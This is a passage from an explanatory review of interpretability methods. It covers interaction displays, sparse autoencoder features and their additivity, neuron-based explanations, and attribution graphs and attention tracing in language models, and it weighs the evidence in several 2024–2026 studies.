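*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) describes a tool that explains a single case by adding one condition at a time. For a winter weekend in the bicycle data, the tool first plots the average prediction for each hour over all the data, which shows peaks at rush hour. Adding the weekend restricts the average to similar days, and a single afternoon peak replaces the rush-hour peaks. Adding winter then lowers the curve. The display keeps the overall curve and the two latest ones, and shades the change made by the newest feature.

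The user can add any number of features, because the tool shows only the combination that applies to the chosen case. But each subset contains at least 50 cases, and eventually there are too few close matches, so after several conditions a subset may include cases that are not very similar. The change that a feature makes also depends on which features the user has already added.

Like conditional replacement, FINCH averages over real cases only. This avoids impossible combinations, such as July in winter, but mixes interactions with correlations. In data on the Titanic, the curve for first-class passengers also reflects other advantages they tended to have. A user could easily attribute the whole difference to class, even if the model relied on something else.

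Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five machine-learning experts. All five understood the idea of subsets, though some needed help once there were several features. They gave the tool 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. An optional view separates the main effect of a new feature, which moves the whole curve up or down, from its interaction effect, which changes the curve's shape. All five experts struggled with this view, and only three eventually felt they understood it. The study didn't compare FINCH with another display, so it can't show whether FINCH is better than heat maps or SHAP scores. But it suggests that even experts may find it easier to notice that a curve has changed than to separate the interaction from the main effect.

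### Hierarchies of words and image regions

Text and images have too many inputs for a plot of each one. In *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, Murdoch (2019) presents a method, developed with Chandan Singh and Bin Yu, that shows how small groups of inputs combine into larger ones. The method works through a neural network's calculation to isolate and score the contribution of any chosen group of words or pixels. It then builds a tree, using these scores to decide which groups to join.

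In the phrase "not very good", for example, "good" might score +2, "very good" +3 and "not" −0.5 (these scores are invented). If the scores for "not" and "very good" added up, the whole phrase would score +2.5. If the tree instead shows −2, the reader can see that "not" interacts with "very good" and reverses its effect.

A tree can show interactions of any order, up to the whole sentence, but only for the groups it contains. If each step joins two groups, the tree for a 20-word sentence has 19 joined groups, out of about a million possible ones. The tree for "not very good" has no score for "not good", so it doesn't show what would happen if someone deleted "very". The score for a group that does appear measures its contribution within this sentence, which may differ from the network's output for those words alone.

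Murdoch reports that, in experiments with people, the hierarchies helped users identify the more accurate of two networks and made them trust a network's outputs more. The first result is more useful because the task has a right answer, while more trust is an improvement only if the network is reliable. Neither test asked people to predict the effect of changing a word, so the experiments don't show whether users understood the interactions in the hierarchies.

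### Choosing a display

| Display | Interactions it can show | What the reader has to do | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves only | None, on the scale where the effects add up | Read one value per feature and add them | Taking steps in log-odds for equal steps in probability |
| Curves and pair maps | Two features | Read every curve and map and add them | Taking a map's colour for the total risk |
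| Conditional curves | Three features, with two conditions per curve | Find the right curve for each feature, then add | Missing a switch to another curve |
| FINCH | Any number, for one case | Compare each curve with the one before | Crediting a feature with the effects of others that go with it |
| Hierarchy | Any number, for groups in the tree | Compare each group with its parts | Taking a group's score for the output without the other words |

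Only the first of these misreadings has experimental support, from Dervovic and colleagues. The others follow from how the displays work, and nobody has measured how often people make them.

The insurance table that includes age shows how much the choice can affect accuracy. If all eight kinds of customer are equally common, the best model with only curves and pair maps is wrong by 1.5 for every one of them, because it cannot represent the three-way interaction. Its price for a healthy young non-smoker would be 3.5 instead of 2. Conditional curves could reproduce the table exactly in a single plot for smoking, with one line for each of the four combinations of age and body mass. The lines would run from 2 to 5, from 3 to 14, from 4 to 9 and from 6 to 31.

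A tool could highlight the one line a customer needs, but an auditor needs all four and has to compare how much high body mass steepens the line at each age. This is the same three-way comparison as in the bar-graph experiments, so drawing the interaction accurately does not make it easy to understand.

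## Whether a language model's internal features can be understood one at a time

The rules and plots described so far explain a model in terms of its inputs. A language model's inputs are words, and an explanation made of words leaves out any concepts the model forms from them. Researchers therefore also look for internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the network, such as one that appears whenever a text mentions surgery. A model can have tens of thousands of these features or more, so nobody could check every combination. Researchers hope that a reader can learn what each feature does separately and then add up the effects of whichever ones are active.

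### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, 768 in the small version of GPT-2. Individual numbers and neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers, so the patterns for different concepts overlap.

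A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these patterns. Its encoder turns the list into a strength for every feature in a large dictionary, with nearly all the strengths at zero. Its decoder holds a fixed list of 768 numbers for each feature, called the feature's direction, and rebuilds the activity as

activity ≈ constant + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …,

where each *z* is a strength and each *d* a direction. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or ask another language model to write the label.

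In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) examines the features active on the word "growing" in an early sentence of *Moby-Dick*. Four are noticeably active. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to words that predict "me", "myself" or "I", and one to verbs about the human body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well. Grindrod chose this example because few features were active. There are usually more, and some are hard to connect with the text.

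### The argument for features that stand alone

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that a list of a model's features is useful only if each feature can be understood without the others. Otherwise a reader would have to consider pairs and larger sets of features, whose number they call "much too large for humans to hold in working memory". One GPT-2 dictionary they discuss has 25,000 features, which form about 312 million pairs. Even the 65 features active on a typical token form 2,080 pairs.

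They call the property they want independent additivity. An explanation *e* has it if

*e*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …) ≈ *e*(*z*₁) + *e*(*z*₂) + …,

so that explaining several features together gives the same result as explaining each one and adding the explanations. What "adding" means depends on the explanation. For lists of numbers it is ordinary addition. For words it usually means putting them side by side, as when "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" describe a big blue bouncy ball. An ordinary sparse autoencoder meets the definition as far as rebuilding the activity is concerned, because its decoder only adds. A dictionary arranged in trees also meets it. In such a dictionary "bird" can be active only when "animal" is, and a reader can treat the whole tree as one unit.

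The claim about working memory is plausible, but Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test it on readers. Even if true, it is not enough to support their conclusion, because it rules out only explanations in which any feature might interact with any other. A dictionary with a few known interactions could still be readable, since most of Du and Sun's students could interpret a two-way or three-way interaction.

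### When a combination gets its own feature

A dictionary can have a separate entry for the combination of two features, so that the reader doesn't have to combine them. Larger dictionaries tend to do something similar even when they aren't designed to, replacing broad features with narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues work through the simplest case, with two yes-or-no features, A and B.

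Without splitting, the dictionary has one feature for A and one for B. When A and B are both present, both features are active and the decoder adds their directions. With splitting, the dictionary has three features, "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B", and at most one is active at a time. The direction of "A and B" is the sum of the directions for A and B, so both dictionaries rebuild the activity equally well.

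Splitting always lowers the average number of active features, so a training penalty on that number always favours it. Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer to minimise description length, meaning the number of bits needed to tell someone which features are active. A feature that is active with probability *p* takes

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits on average. Suppose that A and B are each present 10 per cent of the time.

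| A and B present together | Active features, no splitting | Active features, splitting | Bits, no splitting | Bits, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of the time | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The extra feature uses more bits than it saves when A and B are independent, but it is worth having when they usually occur together. With these numbers, splitting starts to save bits overall once A and B occur together about 2.5 per cent of the time.

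The same reasoning penalises very large dictionaries, because it takes more bits to identify an entry in a longer list. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the cost per token at no more than about

active features × (bits per strength + log₂ of the dictionary's size).

For the GPT-2 dictionary, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, but by this formula identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because the two terms in the bracket were multiplied instead of added.) The comparison is slightly biased towards the sparse autoencoder, which captures only 93 per cent of the variation in the activity, while the other two methods lose nothing.

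In a test on images of handwritten digits, the dictionary with the shortest description consisted of pen strokes that several digits could share. Dictionaries with fewer active features contained nearly whole digits, and those with more contained small fragments. Strokes seem the most natural of these units, though that is the researchers' own impression of the pictures.

Bits are a doubtful measure of a reader's effort. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary, because it is sent only once and its size becomes negligible over a large dataset. But someone who wants to understand a few outputs has to learn the dictionary's entries first, and splitting features can add many entries. In Grindrod's example, a larger dictionary replaces "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green" with six features such as "blue square". With ten shapes and ten colours, 20 features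 would become 100.

Splitting also changes what the remaining features mean. In the three-feature dictionary, the feature with A's direction is active only when B is absent. Someone who saw it active on many examples of A would probably label it "A" and then be surprised to find it inactive on a text that contained both A and B.

### Why additive features can have interacting effects

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activity at one layer. The model then passes that activity through its remaining layers, which do more than add up their inputs. Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and features A and B each raise its input by 1.

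| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0 | 0 |
| A present | 0 | 1 |

The decoder adds the two features perfectly, but the neuron still computes an AND, with a second difference of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues wrote that if features are independently additive, people can understand the effect of changing one feature without understanding the others. For effects on the model's output, this follows only if everything after the chosen layer is also additive.

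Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far real models depart from additivity. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and find the 16 most active features at one layer and token.
2. Choose some of the 16 at random to keep and subtract the others' contributions from the activity. Leave everything else as it was, including whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild.
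3. Run the remaining layers and record one number, such as how strongly the model prefers the correct form of a verb.
4. Repeat for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets.
5. Use 256 of the results to estimate a constant and one effect per feature, then predict the other 128. Do the same with a further effect for each of the 120 pairs.

The main measure is the share of variation in the results that the fitted effects leave unexplained. For the AND neuron, single effects would leave a third unexplained. For the insurance model with two features, they would leave 0.18 unexplained, the same value as Friedman's H².

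Ma and colleagues repeated this for 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. The behaviours included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, recalling a fact and comparing numbers. The median unexplained share was above zero in all 57, as expected, because any departure from additivity in the later layers will produce this result. The size of the share therefore matters more. At the layers used for most comparisons, single effects left between 1.5 and 8.2 per cent of the variation unexplained. For these prompts, adding up separate effects works much better than it does for the insurance table.

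Those layers are fairly late in each model. Earlier features have more layers left in which to interact, and the unexplained share was usually larger for them. When Llama-3.1 8B compared numbers, the unexplained share was 32 per cent at layer 8 and 6 per cent at layer 21, though it rose again to 21 per cent at layer 27. Results on late features therefore don't justify confidence in an explanation that relies on early ones.

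### Whether the learned features deserve the credit

Effects might be nearly additive for any units, simply because little computation remains. To test this, Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that had the same total and spanned the same range of activity. They then kept or removed these mixtures instead of the original features.

The original features left less unexplained than the mixtures did in all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median amount left unexplained was 0.0218 for the features and 0.1196 for the mixtures. Some other results were close to ties. When the same model compared numbers, the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the features did better on only 54 per cent of prompts.

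So the effects of the dictionary's units usually add up better than those of arbitrary mixtures. But arbitrary mixtures are a low standard, and the experiment did not include single neurons, the obvious alternative. More accurate autoencoders also did not necessarily have more additive features. Across six autoencoders for the same layer of a small Gemma model, reconstruction accuracy was almost unrelated to how often single effects gave the wrong direction for a change.

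### What pairs add, and what happens in steering

Pairs improved the predictions further. Ma and colleagues scored how well the predicted order of the feature subsets, from weakest to strongest response, matched the true order, with 1 meaning that the orders are identical. They also tried steering, which means adding feature directions to a model's activity to push it towards some behaviour. They took 16 published features, each at a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, added 1,024 different combinations of them, and recorded the model's accuracy on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions.

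| | Single effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping or removing features: rank agreement, average of 18 settings | 0.9782 | 0.9959 |
| Steering: rank agreement | 0.5874 | 0.7790 |
| Steering: share of variation unexplained | 0.6424 | 0.3891 |

In the first row, single effects alone put the subsets in nearly the right order. Adding pairs helped in all 18 settings, but it also added 120 numbers to an explanation that had 16. Software can use all of these numbers, but a person would be better off with the original 16 and perhaps the two or three largest pairs. The averages don't measure how well that compromise works.

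In steering, by contrast, single effects explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy, so a combination of the features that worked best alone could easily do worse than expected. Adding pair effects still left well over a third of the variation unexplained. With pairs included, rank agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.71 on chemistry questions, but it fell from 0.51 to 0.42 on law and fell slightly in three more of the 14 subjects. Each subject had only 100 questions, which may be too few to estimate 120 pair effects reliably.

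Part of the contrast probably comes from how much each experiment disturbs the model. Removing a feature takes away existing activity at one layer, while steering adds new activity at up to 16 layers. Each addition also changes the activity that later additions act on. Two results fit this explanation. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, single effects left less unexplained in eight of nine cases. In a smaller run of the steering experiment, the unexplained share grew from 26 per cent with six features to 79 per cent with 20.

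These results support reading features separately in late layers and for modest changes. They give much less support to combining several features to control a model. Ma and colleagues estimated a new set of effects for every prompt, so the results also don't show whether a feature's effect is similar across prompts. A reader would need that similarity to learn what a feature does once and for all. A feature could have perfectly additive effects within each prompt and still push the output up in one and down in another, depending on the rest of the model's activity, which the experiment held fixed. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether anyone could predict the model's behavior from these effects, with or without the effects of pairs.

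### Putting interactions into the dictionary

Another response is to stop insisting on an additive decoder. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use "Starbucks" as their example. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can give the company its own feature, which hides its connection to "star" and "coffee". Or it can activate those two features, which is also what it would do for a passage about stargazing over a cup of coffee. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder but adds terms to the decoder for pairs and triples:

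activity ≈ constant + single terms + pair terms + triple terms.

A pair term is proportional to the product of its two features' strengths, so it is zero unless both are active. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction. PolySAE therefore builds all the pair terms from a small set of shared directions, usually about 64, and does the same for triples. For GPT-2, this makes the autoencoder 3 per cent larger.

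The rebuilt activity was about as accurate as before, but when Koromilas and colleagues used a single feature to classify text, for example by language or topic, the average score rose by about 8 points out of 100. The pair terms also reflected more than which features occur together. The strength of a pair term had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its two features were active on the same token. For a simple measure of how the features of an ordinary autoencoder vary together, the correlation was 0.82.

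It is less clear that the pair terms mean something to people. Koromilas and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate from 0 to 1 how well each of 70,000 interactions matched the concept that its two features suggest. It scored 8,550 of them, or 12 per cent, above 0.9. They count these as thousands of additional interpretable concepts, but no person rated them. A reader of this dictionary would also have to give up independent additivity, because each feature's contribution depends on which others are active.

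Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards combined concepts by adding the single directions of two features, without the pair term. Directions from PolySAE moved the model towards the intended concept more than directions from an ordinary autoencoder did for 21 of 27 concepts. This is good evidence that PolySAE learns better single features, perhaps because the pair terms capture information that would otherwise be mixed into those features, but it doesn't directly test the pair terms.

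*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to reduce interactions instead of representing them. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of features. The paper measures interactions at each neuron by setting aside the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input and counting the contributions of all the others, weighted by how strongly the neuron affects the rest of the model.

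This measure is quick to calculate, but it gives only an upper bound on the interaction. If two features contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron that passes on any positive input unchanged, the output is 5. The effects add up, so there is no interaction, but the measure still counts the 2 as interaction. The paper compares the measure with Shapley-Taylor values, one of the interaction indices described earlier, and finds that removing the features each method picks out gives similar results.

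In an ordinary crosscoder for a small story-writing model, the largest feature supplied 30 per cent of the average neuron's input. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy in rebuilding the model's activity. With the penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63 per cent of the performance achieved with all the features, compared with 10 per cent without it. The largest feature could differ between neurons and between tokens, so even this simplified version involves many features.

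The researchers also used the measure to group 1,536 features into 73 clusters, one of which contained 17 features for important objects in a sentence. If people could treat each cluster as one chunk, they would have far fewer units to learn. To test whether the clusters made sense, the researchers showed GPT-4o descriptions of a few features from one cluster and asked which of five other features belonged with them. It chose correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. However, GPT-4o had also written the descriptions, and a theme it can recognise in its own wording may not help a person predict the model's behaviour.

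### Whether features are parts of a word's meaning

Grindrod raises a different objection, that features should not be seen as the ingredients of a word's meaning, as if "king" consisted of "masculine", "royal", "leader" and so on. Grindrod defends holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words, and argues that the success of sparse autoencoders does not count against it.

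The main argument is an analogy. Suppose you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and you could rebuild any word by choosing the right ones, but the columns would not be parts of the words' meanings. Similarly, rebuilding a model's activity from features does not make the features parts of what the words mean.

Grindrod accepts that features people can label are better candidates than strips of paper. But the labels Grindrod samples, such as references to air conditioning systems and information about pilot credentials, look too specific to be basic ingredients. In the "growing" example, the feature for forms of "grow" carries almost all of the meaning, so the meaning has hardly been broken down.

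Training for sparsity can also give features odd boundaries. If a dictionary has a feature for the name "Lily", a feature for women's names may come to mean "women's names except Lily", because that keeps one feature active instead of two. This is called feature absorption, and it is a more practical problem for readers than the dispute about meaning. Readers can't tell from the label "women's names" that there is an exception, and they need to know about the "Lily" feature to understand why. They therefore have to consider the two features together even if their effects on the output are additive. Newer designs that train some features to be more general reduce the problem, though Grindrod doubts that they yield basic units of meaning.

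Grindrod's argument is philosophical and rests on examples, so it doesn't measure how common these problems are. It also poses little problem for the practical use of features. A feature can have a steady, predictable effect on the output without being part of any word's meaning, and an explanation limited to that effect doesn't depend on whether holism is true.

### Using neurons instead

Several studies in 2026 questioned whether researchers need a learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated from preliminary audits of one open model that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activity are considered separately. About 7 per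 cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what one counts as a single job and how much weight one gives weak activity.

Much of the change comes from looking at what a neuron does as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John" in response to both a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the Bible (John, the author of the fourth Gospel). Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that steering models with neurons works about as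 well as steering them with trained methods.

Using neurons as the units of explanation avoids the errors of a second network that only approximates the model. But a neuron, like a feature, adds a fixed direction, multiplied by its strength, to activity that later layers transform, so even neurons that are easy to interpret can still interact. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that some neurons have several roles, and that their interactions with other components distinguish these roles. Given the paper's descriptions of neurons, a judge model could distinguish passages a neuron would respond to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test again used a machine reader and examined one neuron at a time.

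The number of neurons may be the bigger obstacle. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they examined, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, that this still leaves 320 neurons per layer for each token. inneratom-ai also applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

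The 320 neurons in a single layer form 51,040 pairs. Most of those pairs may not interact enough to matter, but even a perfect description of each neuron cannot show a reader which ones do.

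## Tracing connected features in graphs of a model's computation

An attribution graph shows which internal features influenced which others while a language model processed one prompt. A reader can then focus on the pairs it connects instead of considering every pair of active features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how to build these graphs and test them on a small 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the small model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

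### Building a graph for one prompt

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons process each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in six steps.

1. Replace the perceptrons with readable features. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate what the perceptrons put out. Each feature reads the activity at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest versions had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku.
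2. Correct the imitation. For the chosen prompt, they add back whatever the features fail to reproduce. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no meaning that a reader could use.
3. Freeze attention and normalisation. They record how much each token attended to the others and how the model rescaled its activity, then treat these amounts as constants.
4. Calculate the edges. With those amounts fixed, a feature contributes its own strength times a fixed weight to the input of a later feature. The edge between them is this product.
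5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. Group related features by hand into larger nodes, called supernodes.

Pruning has to account for indirect influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "say D" supplies half of the input to "say DAG", and "Digital" supplies four fifths of the input to "say D". The influence of "Digital" along this path is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and its total influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. One version of the calculation ignores minus signs, so a feature that pushes against the output can also rank high.

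About a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues show how the graph for another acronym shrinks with stricter pruning. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from the remaining graph, counting errors and pruned nodes as missing.

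| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

After grouping, the graph for "DAG" is small enough to follow. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying the matching initial, and these promote "say DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph leaves out.

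### Interactions that the edges do not show

The edges into a feature add up to its input, as in an additive explanation, but the feature is active only if that input passes a threshold. Thresholds can create interactions, as in the AND neuron described earlier. Suppose two edges of 1 lead into a feature. If the threshold is 1.5, the feature has a strength of 2 with both inputs and 0 with either alone, so the second difference is 2. If the threshold is 0.5, the strength is 2 with both and 1 with either alone, so the second difference is 0. The graph shows the same two edges in both cases, so a reader also needs the threshold to work out what would happen without one of the inputs.

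Thresholds also limit what a model can compute in one step. Ameisen and colleagues explain this with a feature that should respond whenever two numbers add up to 5. Each number adds its own amount to the feature's input, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two pass the threshold, at least one of the others must too, and the feature will respond to a wrong sum. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, and the model needs intermediate features to produce it.

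In the graph for Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, one intermediate feature responds to a number ending in 6 combined with a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and together with this feature they lead to 95. The intermediate feature gives the reader a name for the interaction, much as a named combination does in a set of rules.

### How well the graphs match the model

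Without the corrections for each prompt, the largest transcoder for the small model led to the same next token as the original model in 50 per cent of cases. To leave out easy tokens, Ameisen and colleagues tested only those that the model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The figure measures how well the features can replace the perceptrons, not how many of the graphs are right.

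With the corrections, the outputs match exactly, but the features could still compute them differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features inside the original model and checking whether the effects agreed with the graph. They ranked pairs of features by influence in the graph and by how much removing the earlier feature affected the later one, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the version with features. One layer later, the effects in the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers, so a single link in the graph deserves more trust than a long chain of links.

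In the addition example, 36 + 59, researchers reversed the features for the final 6 of 36, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph implies, because it depends mostly on other paths. The ones digit became 8, which matches adding 9 to itself. But when they reversed the features for the final 9 of 59, Haiku answered 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would give 92. The graph helped to predict which digit would change, but not its new value.

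Each graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find connections that hold across prompts by looking at the fixed weights between features. Many of the largest weights joined features that are never active together, so those connections never affect an output. When they looked only at features used for adding two-digit numbers, a narrow task, most of the connections were understandable. Someone who sees in one graph that a feature promotes another can't conclude that it always does.

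### Why the model looks back at "Sally"

Freezing attention makes the edges simple to calculate, but the graph then leaves out how features interact to determine where attention goes. How much information an attention head moves from one token to a later one depends on the features at both tokens. The graph shows what information moved, but not why it came from that token. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention frozen when they tested their graphs by changing features, so those tests could not reveal effects that work by redirecting attention.

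Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. A head gives each earlier token a score and then converts the scores into shares of attention. Once normalisation is frozen, the score is

score = Σ *aᵢbⱼwᵢⱼ* + terms for constants and errors,

where *aᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* at the attending token, *bⱼ* is the strength of feature *j* at the attended token, and *wᵢⱼ* is a fixed weight for that head. The sum runs over all pairs with one feature at each token. The formula has the same form as the insurance model, 2 + 3*s* + *b* + 8*sb*. Products of a feature and a constant act as main effects, and products of two features are pairwise interactions. There are no three-way terms, and two features at the same token do not interact in the score.

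Kamath and colleagues use the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" in the output. That shows where the name came from, but not how the model picked out that word. The new method finds two stages:

- At the first "Sally", features for first names interact with features for titles at the preceding "Aunt". Attention heads copy information from "Aunt", and "Sally" gains features that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle.
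- At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles in particular. Both searches lead to "Sally", and the heads copy the name forward.

To test this, they chose the 3 to 10 per cent of heads that contributed most to the link between "Sally" and the second "Aunt". They weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in those heads' calculation of where to attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence for the second stage, because the change left the name in place and affected only whether the heads attended to it. They had to change many heads because other heads would otherwise have compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

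The original graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War has a similar gap. Haiku correctly chooses option B, 1945, but the graph only links the letter B in the question to B in the answer. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend to features meaning "correct answer", and do so more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice between options. They supported this by turning those features down at B and adding them to A or C. But they could not explain in detail how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the earlier steps.

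A clear example of an interaction is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour suited it, and others when it did not. The model did not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one. "Yellow" with "banana" raised the attention score in the first group of heads and lowered it in the second, while "red" with "banana" did the reverse, so the answer depends on the colour and the fruit together. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' calculations changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

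### What a list of pairs leaves out

With a hundred active features at each of two tokens, an attention head's score between them is a sum over 10,000 feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues list the pairs by size and examine the largest, but several may matter at once. One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". Two separate pairs contribute to this completion, as the following table illustrates with invented numbers. Its rows are features at the attending token, "Mary".

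| | Attended token follows "Mary" | Attended token is the name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 3 |

If we remove the "Mary" feature, the score falls by 3 and no longer depends on whether the attended token follows "Mary". If the two 3s were in the other cells, the score would fall by the same amount, but it would no longer depend on whether the token named an aunt or uncle. Every feature has a total of 3 in both versions, so a reader who saw only separate scores for each feature could not tell which dependence had been lost. Kamath and colleagues call even the two-pair account a dramatic oversimplification, since they saw several other contributions.

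How much attention a token gets also depends on the scores of other tokens. If "Sally" scores 3 and the only other token scores 1, "Sally" gets 88 per cent of the attention. If a third token also scores 3, the share for "Sally" falls to 47 per cent, although none of its own pairs has changed. An analyst may therefore need to explain why the model did not attend to other tokens as well as why it attended to one. The method calculates the pairs for every token, including negative ones, but the analyst still has to look through them to find the important ones.

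Kamath and colleagues also had to give up some of the simplicity of the original graphs. The number of routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder at every layer and connecting only neighbouring layers. However, the effects that pass through the perceptrons are no longer linear, so an edge may describe only small changes around the prompt.

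### Grouping features into larger nodes

Supernodes are chunks in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, since the reader handles several features as one unit. In the acronym graph, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features promote the same later features, so combining them into one supernode removes detail the reader doesn't need.

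A group can also hide details that matter. Suppose one feature in a group adds 3 to the input of a later feature and another subtracts 2. The edge from the group is +1, which makes the group look unimportant, but removing either member alone would have a larger effect than removing the whole group. Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing members that promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. Halford and colleagues' point about chunks still applies, because a reader has to expand the group to answer a question about one of its members.

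Labels can also oversimplify the features they cover. To explain why the small model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", Ameisen and colleagues grouped features for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities under one label. The group also includes features with several unrelated meanings, including a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. This grouping is reasonable for explaining one prompt, but a reader who took the label as a general description of the features would misinterpret them on other prompts.

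The transcoder groups some features before an analyst does. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen, a version with separate features for each layer had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. In one comparison, it cut the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But it hid a sequence in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the original model also uses this reinforcement, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate about the mechanism.

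Ameisen and colleagues choose groups of features according to the claim they want to illustrate. They tried clustering features automatically, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent the groups were. They also deliberately did not test whether the simplified diagrams were enough to explain the output, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. Another analyst might group the features in the same graph differently and give a different explanation.

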